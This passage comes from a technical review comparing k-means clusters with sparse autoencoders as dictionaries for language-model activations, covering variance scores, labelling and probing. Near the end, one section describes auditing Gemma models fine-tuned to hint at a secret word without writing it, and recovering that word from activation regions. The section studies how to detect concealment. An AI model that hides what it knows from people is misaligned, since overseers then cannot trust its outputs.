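With $R = 14$ and $m = 512$, this is $1 - 2^{-28/512}$, or about 4%. Explaining 80% of such data would take at least 594 bits, so k-means would need $2^{594}$ centroids. With 14 bits, 80% is possible only if there are at most about 12 such coordinates. By the same formula, the score of 87.4% at layer 3 would require at most about 9 coordinates, and the 75.1% at layer 4 at most about 14.

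The activations of Pythia-70M are therefore very different from a round Gaussian cloud in 512 dimensions. They could differ from it in at least two ways. They might form clusters. If they lay in 16,384 tight clumps scattered at random, k-means would explain nearly all of their variance, even though that variance could be about equal in every direction. Or they might have no clusters but vary mainly along a few directions.

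Suppose the data is Gaussian, with 80% of the variance in one direction and the remaining 20% spread equally over the other 511. Around 45 codes spaced along the main direction would explain almost 80% of the variance. The other 16,000 or so codes could add very little, because even the best 14-bit description explains less than 81%. K-means would therefore score about as well on this data as it does on Pythia, even though the data has no clusters.

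Increasing the number of centroids from 4,096 to 16,384, which adds two bits, reduced the unexplained variance from 14.3% to 12.6% at layer 3 (a 12% cut) and from 28.0% to 24.9% at layer 4 (an 11% cut). If layer 3 behaved like 9 equal coordinates, two more bits could have cut the error by over a quarter. By the same formula, the actual cuts correspond to about 22 coordinates at layer 3 and about 24 at layer 4. So a small number of bits explains most of the variance, and later bits have to describe many more directions, each with little variance. Either a few dominant directions or a few widely separated groups of activations would produce this pattern.

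Adding more centroids is a poor way to match an SAE's reconstruction. If the error at layer 3 kept falling at the same rate, k-means would need more than 300 million centroids to explain 95% of the variance. The real number would probably be higher, since the rate should keep slowing as the easier directions run out.

SAEs seem to depend even less on the number of entries. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs on two sets of vectors that describe pixels in satellite data. With 16 active entries, quadrupling the dictionary from 512 to 2,048 entries changed the share explained by less than one percentage point, whereas changing $L_0$ had a large effect. K-means gained 1.7 and 3.1 points when Heimersheim quadrupled its dictionary. The data are too different for a close comparison, but in both cases the number of entries mattered little over the range tested.

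### Scores on random data

Running k-means on artificial data without clusters would help show whether it is capturing clusters or dominant directions. Heimersheim recognised that he needed this baseline and tentatively reported that k-means also explained 70–85% of the variance of "random data". However, he said that he had not checked the code at all and that nobody should trust the number.

He didn't state the covariance of the random data (how much it varied in each direction and how its coordinates were correlated), and the meaning of the result depends on it. If the variance was equal in all 512 directions, 14 bits can explain only 4% of the variance in new data, so a score of 70% would have to be a mistake. Scoring the clusters on the points k-means was fitted to would raise the figure, but probably not to 70%. With six points per cluster, the means of random groups would explain a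 sixth of the variance of their members, and k-means could improve on this only modestly because random points in 512 dimensions are nearly the same distance apart.

If the random data instead had the same covariance as the activations, scores of 70–85% would be quite possible. That result would be important because k-means would then score as well on unclustered data with a few dominant directions as on real activations, so the original scores would not be evidence of clusters.

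SAE scores raise a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes, including versions with random weights. In many settings, the usual quality metrics were similar for trained and random models. A random transformer has not learned any features, but it still receives real text, so its activations reflect which tokens occur and how often. In the satellite study, autoencoders with 16 active entries explained 78% of the variance in one data set and 53% in the other even when their dictionary vectors stayed untrained. Training the dictionaries raised this to 97% and 92%.

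An explained variance of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing what a trivial method would score on the same data. For k-means on activations, the most useful comparison would be k-means on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. Any advantage over that baseline would come from structure that the covariance doesn't capture, such as clusters or sparse sums.

### A few very large activations

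A few unusually large activations could also produce a high score, as the two outer points did in the example with four numbers. Heimersheim's published script keeps the first position of every passage, where many transformers have such activations. This may have inflated his scores, but he doesn't report how large these activations are in Pythia-70M.

The possible effect is easy to calculate. If the large activations account for a share $s$ of the variance and one centroid reproduces them almost exactly, the overall score is

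$$s + (1 - s)\, q$$

where $q$ is the share of the remaining variance that the other centroids explain. If first-position activations were ten times as far from the mean as ordinary ones, $s$ would be 0.44, as in the earlier calculation. The score of 87.4% at layer 3 would then mean that k-means explained 78% of the variance among ordinary tokens, and the score of 75.1% at layer 4 would mean 56%. If they were thirty times as far away, $s$ would be 0.88. A dictionary could then match the best k-means score without distinguishing any two ordinary tokens.

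Formula $B$ is much less sensitive to this, because the first position contributes only one ratio in every 128. Large activations would also explain why Heimersheim found the two formulas proportional. Suppose that every SAE reconstructs the large activations almost perfectly and that ordinary activations are all about equally far from the mean. If $u$ is the unexplained share for ordinary tokens, then $A = (1-s)\,u$ and $B = \tfrac{127}{128}\,u$. The ratio $A/B$ is then the same for every SAE at one layer but changes between layers if $s$ does, which is the pattern Heimersheim observed. This doesn't prove that large activations are the cause, because activations that vary in length more gradually could give the same pattern. Fitting and scoring the clusters again without the first position would test the explanation directly.

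The inflation would affect SAEs as well as k-means, since an SAE can also devote an entry to the large activations, and would make the two methods look more alike than they are. When $s$ is 0.88, a method that explained none of the ordinary variance would score 88%, and one that explained half of it would score 94%.

### How much each description contains

$L_0$ gives a poor idea of how much information a description contains. Naming one code out of 16,384 takes 14 bits. Naming a set of 32 active entries out of 16,384 takes

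$$\log_2 \binom{16384}{32} \approx 330 \text{ bits}$$

This is less than $32 \times 14 = 448$ because the order of the entries doesn't matter. The 32 amplitudes of an SAE code would add 256 bits at eight bits each, for a total of about 590. That is about 40 times as much information as the cluster label, but far less than the 8,192 bits of the original activation.

In Engels's GPT-2 test, identifying one of 3,072 centroids takes 11.6 bits and leaves 13% of the variance unexplained. His SAE leaves 5% unexplained, but if it has the same number of entries, identifying its 32 active ones takes about 253 bits, not counting their amplitudes. A single code would therefore be much more efficient if the only goal were to compress activations roughly.

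Interpretability depends on how many dictionary entries a person has to understand, as well as on the number of bits in each description. A description that picks 32 entries from a list of 3,072 can reuse each entry in many combinations. But comparing an SAE and k-means at equal dictionary size, as both Heimersheim and Engels did, gives the SAE a much longer description of each activation. K-means would need $2^{253}$ centroids to have a description of 253 bits, so no experiment can compare the two at equal length just by enlarging the k-means dictionary.

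The PCA results have the same complication. A combination of 100 principal components and one cluster is described by 100 amplitudes and a cluster label. All the components are always active, so the description doesn't have to indicate which ones are. An SAE with the same $L_0$ has a longer description because it must also indicate which entries are active.

### Preserving the model's output

Explained variance weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which may be quite different from how much that direction affects the rest of the network. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates. The first is either 10 or −10 and has no effect on later layers. The second is either 1 or −1 and determines whether the next word is singular or plural. A dictionary with the codes $(10, 0)$ and $(-10, 0)$ explains 99% of the variance but loses the coordinate that affects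 the prediction. If the codes are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ instead, the dictionary explains only 1% of the variance, but the prediction doesn't change.

To test a dictionary by its effect on the output, researchers run the model, replace the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, and let the later layers continue from there. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an informal study of TopK autoencoders, makes this replacement in the residual stream and reports variance explained as a separate measure. The loss in next-token prediction then rises from $\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}$ to $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$. To put the increase on a scale from 0 to 1, they compare it with the damage from deleting the activations altogether:

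$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{del}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{del}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}}$$

The score depends on what "deleting" means. *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance* recommends replacing every activation with the mean, but notes that some people set the features to zero instead. Suppose the loss is 2.5 normally, 5 with the reconstructions, 7.5 with the mean and 12.5 with zeros. The same dictionary then scores 0.5 using the mean and 0.75 using zeros. An advantage of using the mean is that the score matches explained variance. A k-means dictionary with a single centroid returns the mean for every activation, so it scores exactly 0 on both this score and explained variance.

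Activation errors of the same size can also have very different effects on the output. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* compares SAE reconstructions with activations moved the same distance in random directions, using KL divergence to measure how much each changes the model's next-token probabilities. In the residual stream, the SAE reconstructions changed the probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random errors. For attention block outputs, the factor was between 0.9 and 1.7. Random errors fall mostly along directions that have little effect on later layers, whereas an SAE's errors seem to include information that the model uses. K-means errors may well include such information too, since two activations in one region can differ in ways that affect the next-token prediction.

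Heimersheim tested only reconstruction. He thought the effect on the model's loss mattered more, and that SAEs might do much better than clusters on that measure.

Rumbelow measured both for Exemplar Partitioning, which builds its regions from a stream of activations using a distance threshold. The test used a coarse dictionary of 203 regions for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where activations have 2,304 dimensions. Rumbelow reconstructed each activation by multiplying the best-matching unit vector in the dictionary by an amplitude. The vectors were either the regions' exemplars or the means of their members.

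| Measure from SAEBench | Region means | Exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.531 | 0.496 |
| Cross-entropy score (next-token loss) | 0.524 | 0.455 |
| KL-divergence score | 0.540 | 0.469 |
| Average cosine with the original activation | 0.703 | 0.652 |

A label for one of 203 regions contains at most 7.7 bits, and the amplitude is one additional number. Together they explain half the variance in 2,304 dimensions, which again suggests that the activations are far from a round cloud, where the best of 203 directions would explain less than 1%. But the reconstructions are crude. A cosine of 0.70 is an angle of about 45 degrees, and the model loses nearly half of the predictive benefit that the score measures.

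The means did better than the exemplars on all four measures, including those based on the model's output. Exemplars have the advantage that their directions come from activations the model produced, but this did not make their reconstructions less disruptive. Explained variance and the cross-entropy score were nearly equal in this test. The two-coordinate example shows that they can differ, so both should be measured on a new model or layer.

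These scores are hard to compare with the 72–87% on Pythia. Rumbelow's dictionary is about 80 times smaller than Heimersheim's largest one, the model is about 30 times larger, and SAEBench's explained variance has not always followed formula $A$. A participant in Heimersheim's thread expected clustering to work less well on larger models. They thought small models mostly represent which token is present, which one label can capture, while an activation in a larger model may belong to several clusters at once. Rumbelow's lower scores fit this prediction, but the smaller dictionary alone could explain them. A fair test would fit the same number of centroids to small and large models, leave out the first position in both, and report the loss as well as the explained variance.

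## What clusters and codes tell a human reader

A centroid can approximate the activations in its region poorly and still identify a group that people recognise. But k-means and vector quantization return only numbered groups, so someone has to work out what the members of each group have in common and check whether that answer is right.

### Labelling a cluster

The most direct way to label a cluster is to read the tokens whose activations fall in it. Yu and colleagues draw a word cloud of each code's 100 most frequent tokens, leaving out punctuation and common words. Word clouds are quick to read, but they omit the surrounding text, which can lead to labelling mistakes. Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to name clusters of program tokens. Without the surrounding code in the prompt, GPT-4o labelled "<" an "Opening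 Bracket", although the programs used it to constrain a type.

A reader can also interpret an activation without fixed clusters. *Mechanistic interpretability through clustering*, a short forum post, picks one activation and lists the examples whose activations are closest to it at the same stage of the network. In a transformer trained to add four-digit numbers, these neighbours helped separate the steps that add digits from those that handle the carry.

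A researcher can also label a centroid without reading any text, by decoding it into tokens. A language model's last step scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing the final activation with a vector for that token. The logit lens applies this step to a vector from an earlier layer, and the highest-scoring tokens become the label. Rumbelow decodes exemplars in this way. Because the label is always a list of tokens, the method suits a cluster about the moon better than one for the full stop at the end of a sentence. The full-stop cluster might decode to words that often start the next sentence.

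Language models can label thousands of clusters. In work by Sharma and colleagues, computer science students first labelled 500 clusters by hand. The researchers then gave a language model worked examples and notes on ambiguous symbols, and reduced 1,724 raw labels to 43 standard tags. They report that the model's labels were often more consistent than the students'. But consistent labels can still be wrong, for example if a model labels every "<" an opening bracket, even where it means "less than".

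Whichever method is used, the label tends to describe what the members share most strongly. Rumbelow gives the example of a grammatical role that always appears with a more prominent feature for the word itself. Small regions may separate the roles, but their labels may still describe only the word.

### Concepts in BERT and in code

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Fahim Dalvi and colleagues collected BERT's activations for about 210,000 word occurrences in news text and grouped each layer's activations into 1,000 clusters. Three annotators then labeled 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer, one at a time, with the original sentences in view. They judged 243 (87%) meaningful. Their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

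A cluster counted as meaningful if people could find any linguistic relation among its words, including a shared ending or a capital letter. The 87% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often people would find a relation in a random group of words. Dalvi and colleagues also dropped grammatical words such as "the", words that occurred only once, and words that occurred more than ten times, so the result doesn't cover the most common words in English.

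Some clusters were more specific than part-of-speech tags. Two neighbouring clusters both contained decimal numbers, but one held percentages and the other amounts of money. A standard part-of-speech tagger labels both "cardinal number". Only 30% of the 1,000 clusters had a single part of speech for at least 90% of their tokens, and merging the tags into nine broad classes raised this to 50%. One cluster grouped words for women, such as "Moms" and "Granny", with "housekeeper" and "Maid". It also included "housekeeping" from a headline about welfare staff that didn't mention anyone's gender.

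Many clusters needed several labels. Under the labelling scheme, a cluster of German footballers' first names at the start of sentences would get separate labels for nationality, sport, type of name and position in the sentence. The 279 clusters produced 174 different labels. The annotators also judged that 142 of 187 clusters could merge with their nearest neighbour into a larger meaningful group, so the clustering often splits one concept into parts.

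*ConceptX* (2022) turned this procedure into an annotation platform that also labels clusters automatically by matching them to linguistic tags. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) used the same clustering to explain individual predictions, and showed separate clusters for different facets of the word "trump".

Sharma and colleagues compared clusters with the syntactic types that a parser assigns to the tokens in a program. They first removed very frequent tokens such as "int" and ";", which otherwise formed large, uninformative clusters. They then used k-means to form 350 clusters from the last layer of CodeBERT, a model trained on code. In 328 of the clusters, at least 90% of the tokens had the same type. These 328 clusters covered only 36 types, about half of those available, so many clusters shared a type and must have differed in some other way.

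Some clusters fitted no single tag because they mixed control flow, error handling and identifiers. Sharma and colleagues interpret these as combinations of features that the model has learned, but k-means may instead have grouped tokens that had no better centroid nearby. A reader can't tell which explanation is right from a list of members. One could test the first by checking whether each member has all the supposed features.

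### From single words to topics

The published examples range from one word in one setting to whole subject areas:

| Members share | Example | Model |
|---|---|---|
| One word in one setting | "org" in Java import paths | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Spelling | Variable names ending in 1, such as "tab1" and "sum1" | CodeBERT |
| Word form | Superlatives ending in "est" | BERT |
| Role in a program | "public", "private", "protected" | CodeBERT |
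| Purpose | "abs", "max", "floor", "pow" | CodeBERT |
| Kind of name | Baseball players, such as "Jeter" and "Ramirez" | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Topic | "insurgents", "militias", "detainees" | Qwen2.5-3B |

Researchers chose these examples because they were clear, so the table doesn't show how common each kind is. The training text also affects which kinds appear. Yu and colleagues found the last two in a codebook trained on news articles about sport, world affairs, business and technology. Heimersheim thought each of his k-means clusters for Pythia-70M seemed to have a single meaning, but he only skimmed them.

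The Qwen experiment splits k-means clusters in two until there are 2,048, and its interface finds places where consecutive tokens fall into chosen clusters. A cluster for "was" and "were", followed by either of two verb clusters and then any of three preposition clusters, gives six sequences, and all six returned coherent phrases. A reader can therefore search for a phrase by combining clusters, even though each token has only one label.

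### Explaining a prediction with a cluster

Some methods explain a prediction by finding the tokens that influenced it most. In code, one such token may be "<", which could be a comparison, part of a type, or the start of a PHP tag. Sharma and colleagues add the label of the cluster containing the token's activation. In a user study on recognising programming languages, adding these labels raised their measure of how well people understood the explanations by 37 percentage points.

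In the word-cloud study by Garg and colleagues, participants agreed more about the codebook's word clouds (0.86) than about those from clustering (0.59), on the same kind of scale as before. High agreement shows only that people read a word cloud the same way, and the concept they see in it can still suggest the wrong prediction.

Yu and colleagues used three language models to rank the explanations from a codebook, k-means and hierarchical clustering. The codebook had the best average rank in 8 of 12 combinations of model and data set, hierarchical clustering in 3, and k-means in 1. The language models received each text with its correct label and the network's prediction, then ranked how well the concepts fitted. A list of sports words could therefore rank higher for the prediction "sport" whether or not the network had used that concept.

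To compare their codebook with an SAE, Yu and colleagues turned a pretrained SAE into a set of clusters. They assigned each token to its most active SAE entry and represented each cluster by its average activation. They then removed the assigned direction from the activation that determines the model's answer. On news articles, this changed the model's confidence by 0.338, compared with 0.444 for the codebook. On film reviews, the changes were 0.058 and 0.296. But the codebook was trained on texts for the same task, and keeping only the top SAE entry discards the other entries that the SAE adds to it. The experiment therefore compares two clusterings and can't show whether one code is better than a sum of several entries.

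### Telling clusters from decoys

The Qwen experiment tested whether a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could recognise that examples came from one cluster. It used the 20 best-matching examples for each cluster, each a marked token with up to 25 tokens on either side. The judge received two shuffled sets of 20 examples, one from a single cluster and the other with one example from each of 20 other clusters. It had to identify the single-cluster set, so guessing would be right half the time.

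Over 500 trials per dictionary, the judge was correct about 97% of the time for clusters and about 79% of the time for an SAE with 65,536 entries on the same layer of the same model. Accuracy was already nearly perfect for the 64 clusters at the top of the tree, although one might expect a dictionary about 1,000 times larger to have narrower and clearer entries.

However, the test selected examples much more strictly for clusters, as its author points out. Each of the 64 clusters had about 161,000 candidates, so the top 20 were the best 0.01%. An SAE entry had about 39 candidates on average, so its top 20 were about half of them and included many weak activations. Splitting the data into 2,048 clusters wouldn't remove the problem, because each cluster would still have about 5,000 candidates and the top 20 would be the best 0.4%.

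Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, found that weak activations are harder to interpret. They showed a judge five snippets, four that activated an SAE entry and one that did not, and asked which was the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The four active snippets always came from the same tenth of the entry's range of activation strengths, and accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest tenth than for the weakest. When the researchers did the task themselves, they found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time among the strongest activations.

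An effect of this size could explain much of the difference between 79% and 97%, though the two tasks are too different to be sure. A fairer test would pick examples at random from each cluster and from all the tokens that activate each SAE entry. The current result shows that the centres of clusters are coherent, but it doesn't show that clusters are easier to interpret than SAE entries.

The decoy test also makes clusters of a single word look good. If the marked token is "was" in all 20 examples, the judge can easily tell them from 20 unrelated tokens. Sorting a text's tokens alphabetically would produce equally recognisable groups without a neural network. Using decoys that contain the same tokens as the real set would test whether clusters capture anything about context.

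In another test, Paulo and Belrose used five snippets that all activated the same SAE entry, but took the intruder from a different tenth of the entry's activation strengths than the other four. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak intruder among very strong activations 51% of the time, but did no better than chance when the other four were weak. Strong and weak activations of one entry can therefore mean noticeably different things, and a code without an amplitude, such as a cluster label, does not record that difference.

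### Replacing an activation with a centroid

A coherent cluster of examples might still correspond to nothing that affects what the model does. The Qwen experiment tested for such an effect by replacing the layer 20 activation at the last token of a prompt. The new activation was in the same direction from the mean as a chosen centroid, and as far from the mean as the original activation.

In one example, the prompt ended with "import java", which the model would normally continue with ".io.InputStream". With the centroid for "org" in import paths, it continued with ".jboss.modules.ModuleIdentifier", as if the prompt had ended with "org". In the other, the prompt ended mid-sentence with "was". With the centroid for a full stop at the end of a sentence, the model began its continuation with a capital letter.

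The two Qwen examples show that a centroid can change the output, but they don't give a success rate. Tamkin and colleagues measured the effect of swapping codes over 500 pairs of states, in a network trained with codebooks. Both Qwen examples also use clusters for one token in one setting. An activation from a real "org" token might have had the same effect, and the examples don't show what the centroid of a broad topic would do.

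### Region means as concept detectors

Exemplar Partitioning, Rumbelow's method of building regions with a distance threshold, has more systematic results. One test uses *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for how well methods detect and steer concepts in a language model. The benchmark's 500 concept names come from automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope SAE entries, such as "references to debugging processes and tools".

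GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contained each concept. The negative examples were ordinary replies from the model under study. The test set also had harder negatives that used a related word in a different sense. For a concept about rivers, such a text might use "bank" in the financial sense.

For each concept, Rumbelow used 144 labelled training texts, half of which contained the concept. A text's score for a region was the highest cosine similarity between any of the text's token activations and the region's mean. Rumbelow chose the region whose scores best separated the training texts as the concept's detector, then tested it on 72 new texts.

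The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than one without it. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. These are the averages at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, with the comparison scores taken from AxBench:

| Detector | Use of labelled texts | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the means of positive and negative activations | Compute a direction | 0.946 |
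| Linear probe | Train a direction | 0.946 |
| Region mean, from 5,796 regions | Choose a region | 0.937 |
| Bag of words | Train a classifier on the words | 0.931 |
| SAE entry, from 16,384 entries | Choose an entry | 0.911 |
| Exemplar, from the same 5,796 regions | Choose a region | 0.832 |
| SAE entry whose description supplied the concept | None | 0.755 |

Region means did better than SAE entries chosen by the same rule, and almost as well as directions computed from the labels, even though there were fewer means to choose from. But the detector scores every token by its similarity to a region's mean, including tokens outside the region. Suppose a token has a cosine of 0.60 with the mean of region A and 0.65 with the mean of region B, and is assigned to B because B's exemplar is nearest. Its one-hot code records only B, but a detector for A gives it a score of 0.60. The result therefore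 supports using centroids as directions, but provides little evidence about one-hot codes.

The way Rumbelow computes the means makes the good scores less surprising. A region's mean is the average of its members after subtracting a common centre, so it is roughly the difference between those activations and typical ones. The best simple supervised method also subtracts one average from another. If a region contains mostly activations for a concept, its mean should point in a similar direction to the one the supervised method finds. An exemplar is only one activation, so it retains other properties of its token that averaging would reduce, which may be why exemplars did worse.

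The bag-of-words classifier uses only the words in a text, not the network's activations, and scored within 0.006 of the region means. Vocabulary alone must therefore distinguish most of these texts, even with the harder negatives. A high score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a region represents an abstract concept rather than a group of related words.

The benchmark named each concept after the description of one SAE entry, but these entries detected their concepts with an average AUROC of only 0.755, the lowest score in the table. Using labelled texts to search the same SAE for better entries raised the average to 0.911, so the described entry was often not the best detector of its concept. Rumbelow also used labelled texts to choose regions, so it is unclear how accurate a region's own label would be.

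### Predicting labels from one-hot codes

Rumbelow's probing test uses one-hot codes. Each token in a text gets the label of its nearest exemplar, and the text is represented by a list of the fraction of its tokens in each region. If 6 of 100 tokens fall in region 12, the list has 0.06 in position 12. A linear classifier then uses this list to predict properties such as a person's profession, the sentiment of a review, or the language of the text. The baseline classifier uses the average of the text's raw activations instead.

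At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the classifier on 203 regions was 78.6% accurate, compared with 95.9% for the reference. Larger dictionaries came closer:

| Regions | Share of the reference accuracy |
|---|---|
| 203 | 82% |
| 1,193 | 85% |
| 5,129 | 89% |
| 20,295 | 90.5% |

These ratios make the loss look smaller than it is. The classifiers answer yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score 50% if both answers are equally common. The reference then scores 45.9 percentage points above chance, while the 203 regions score 28.6 points above it, or 62% as much. With 20,295 regions, the figure is about 80%, so using a hundred times as many regions recovers about half of the loss.

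A classifier restricted to one of the 203 regions was 64.1% accurate, almost the same as the 65.2% for a classifier restricted to one coordinate of the activations. Single coordinates are a weak baseline, because one coordinate of the residual stream need not mean anything by itself. Accuracy was 70.8% with five regions and 78.0% with five coordinates.

The classifier also receives a code for every token, so a text of 100 tokens gives it 100 codes. Their frequencies can reveal the text's topic or language even if each code carries little information about its token. The results show that one-hot codes retain much of the information needed to classify whole texts, which is an easier task than recovering every feature of a single activation.

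### Overlap with SAE features

If regions and SAE entries find the same concepts, they should respond to the same tokens. Rumbelow compared the dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with a Gemma Scope SAE of about 16,000 entries. For each region, the comparison takes the 100 tokens whose activations are most similar to its exemplar or mean. For each SAE entry, it takes up to 100 of the tokens that activate it most strongly. The overlap between the two sets $A$ and $B$ is

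$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

Two sets of 100 tokens with an $F_1$ of 0.3 share 30 tokens. When Rumbelow matched each region to the SAE entry with the highest overlap, the average overlap was between 0.25 and 0.34, depending on the threshold and on whether exemplars or means represented the regions. Some pairs were nearly identical, with an overlap of up to 0.98. When means represented 20,295 regions, 11% of the regions had a match above 0.5, but only 6.7% of SAE entries matched a region that well.

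An overlap of 0.3 is far above chance, since two random sets of 100 from the 300,000 or more tokens scored would almost never share even one. But as Rumbelow notes, a low overlap doesn't prove that either method misses concepts that the other finds. Suppose a region and an SAE entry both respond to the same 10,000 tokens of legal text but rank them in unrelated orders. Their top-100 lists would share one token on average, giving an $F_1$ of about 0.01 even though both represent the same concept. Comparing all the tokens in a region with all those that activate an entry would avoid this problem, but it would require deciding how strong an activation must be to count.

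### Finding a hidden word

In the last test, Rumbelow looks for a concept that a model avoids mentioning. The test uses 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it, an instruction-tuned model from Google, each fine-tuned to give clues about a different secret word, such as "gold", without writing it. For each version, Rumbelow built a dictionary from layer 32 activations in 500 conversations, using only two fixed formatting tokens at the start of each reply. These tokens never contain the secret word.

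Rumbelow then ran the original model on the same conversations and kept the regions that contained activations from the fine-tuned model but none from the original. Rumbelow labelled each of these regions by comparing its mean with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. In 17 of the 21 models, the secret word was among the top four tokens for at least one region, and in 12 of those it came first. Two more models, for "book" and "song", had recognisable regions whose top tokens were related words such as "novels" and "musicians". Rumbelow found no recognisable region for "rock" or "salt", even at six other layers.

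The secret word would be very unlikely to appear among the top four tokens of a large vocabulary by chance in so many models. But Rumbelow knew each word when choosing which region to report. Someone who didn't know it would have to choose from the list of candidates. One rule is to look only at the two regions where activations from the fine-tuned model most outnumber those from the original. Under this rule, the secret word was among the top four tokens for only 13 of the 21 models. The rule missed "cat", "chair", "cloud" and "blue", which all had readable regions elsewhere in the list. The region for "cloud" had only five activations, compared with 335 for "flame".

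Rumbelow also gave the tokens from the top-ranked region to a language model that was trying to guess the word. This improved the guesses for "gold", "smile" and "moon" but worsened them for "chair" and "flag". For "chair", the region's tokens were words like "Sure" and "OK", which probably reflect how the model begins its replies. For "flag", the guesser often answered "banner".

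## What one active element loses when features combine

A region usually gets its label from the feature that its members share most strongly. But an activation can have several features at once, and a one-hot dictionary describes it with only one entry. Each entry therefore has to stand for a combination of features.

### Counting combinations

Rumbelow uses colour words to illustrate the problem. The activation for "red" might have a strong feature for the colour, a weaker one for the language of the sentence, and a still weaker one for the word's grammatical role. If every combination of 10 colours, 5 languages and 4 roles can occur, a one-hot dictionary needs $10 \times 5 \times 4 = 200$ entries to distinguish them. An additive dictionary, which rebuilds an activation as a sum of entries, needs only $10 + 5 + 4 = 19$, with three active at a time.

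If each of $m$ features is either present or absent, there are $2^m$ combinations. A one-hot dictionary needs an entry for each combination, while an additive dictionary needs only $m$ entries. A one-hot dictionary with 16,384 entries can therefore cover every combination of just 14 such features.

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, make the general argument by comparing the number of parameters a method has with the number of regions it can distinguish. In k-means and other one-hot methods, the number of regions grows in proportion to the number of parameters, while a sparse code with $k$ active elements can distinguish up to about $2^k$ regions. They attribute the gain to reusing parameters across regions. Clustering gives each region its own parameters, whereas an additive dictionary can use the same vector for French in the code of every French word.

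In this example, the additive code is as long as the code with one active element. Naming one of 200 combinations takes 7.6 bits, and naming a colour, a language and a role separately takes $3.3 + 2.3 + 2 = 7.6$ bits. But the additive code needs fewer vectors, so there is less to learn, store and interpret.

### A feature without an entry of its own

A one-hot dictionary with fewer than 200 entries can still reconstruct these activations well. Suppose each colour, language and role has its own vector of length 1, all 19 vectors are at right angles, and the activation is

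$$x = 3\,c_i + 2\,l_j + r_k$$

where $c_i$ is the vector for the colour, $l_j$ for the language and $r_k$ for the role. The three vary independently, and all values are equally likely. A factor with weight $w$ and $n$ values then contributes $w^2(1 - 1/n)$ to the variance. Colour contributes $9 \times 0.9 = 8.1$, language $4 \times 0.8 = 3.2$ and role $1 \times 0.75 = 0.75$, for a total of 12.05.

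| Features captured | Clusters needed | Additive entries needed | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 10 | 10, one active | 67% |
| Colour and language | 50 | 15, two active | 94% |
| Colour, language and role | 200 | 19, three active | 100% |

The ten clusters that follow colour explain as much variance as any ten clusters can. Ten centroids, measured from the overall mean, span at most nine dimensions because their weighted sum is zero. The nine directions with the most variance are those along which colour varies, and their variance totals exactly 8.1.

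Further clusters bring smaller gains. Each new cluster that separates a language within a colour adds 0.66 percentage points. Separating a role within a colour would add only 0.2 points, so k-means does better by separating languages first. After 50 clusters, each additional one adds 0.04 points, and someone looking for an elbow in the error curve would probably stop there. Every cluster would then contain all four roles in equal numbers, so its label would give no information about the role.

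A dictionary can thus explain 94% of the variance even when one feature has no entry of its own. The model may still use that feature to predict the next word, since a word's grammatical role affects which words can follow it. K-means explained 72–87% of the variance on Pythia-70M, but we can't infer from this which features its centroids distinguish.

Additive dictionaries can also explain much of the variance while missing most of the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations of 100 numbers, each the sum of about 20 out of 3,200 known features, and trained SAEs with 3,200 entries on them. When some features were much more frequent than others, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them frequent ones. The fourth, TopK,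 recovered 43%, and it recovered 99.9% when all features were equally frequent. These SAEs had enough entries for every feature, so the failures came from training, whereas a one-hot dictionary of that size has too few entries for the combinations of features, however well it is trained.

### The colour-pair test

Rumbelow tested how regions divide when two features occur together, using 300 prompts of the form "40 (blue) red", each with a number, a colour in brackets and a different final colour. The prompts covered all six ordered pairs of three colours, with 50 prompts per pair. Rumbelow applied Exemplar Partitioning to the last-token activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using several distance thresholds.

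The table compares the regions with two ways of sorting the prompts, using the adjusted Rand index. The index is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree only by chance.

| Regions | Agreement with final colour | Agreement with colour pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 29 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The three coarse regions match the final colours exactly. Their score of 0.57 against the six pairs is what a perfect grouping by final colour would get. With a finer threshold, the regions separate the pairs, and another search found a threshold that gave six regions, one per pair. But the finer regions don't isolate the colour in brackets. "(Blue) red" and "(blue) yellow" are in different regions, and nothing in their labels shows that they share blue.

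In another version with 200 prompts, yellow appeared only in brackets. The coarse dictionary had two regions, for red and blue. The finer one had four, because yellow split each of these in two without getting its own region.

The distances to the exemplars contained more information than the labels. With three regions, the nearest exemplar was always the one for the final colour, the second nearest was the one for the colour in brackets, and the furthest was the one for the absent colour. A one-hot code discards this ranking. Rumbelow cautions that the distances aren't an additive decomposition, because an activation close to both A and B isn't necessarily their sum.

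The test is too small to show that storing every combination takes more entries, because an additive dictionary with separate entries for final and bracketed colours would also need six. With ten colours, the additive dictionary would need 20 entries, while a one-hot dictionary would need 90.

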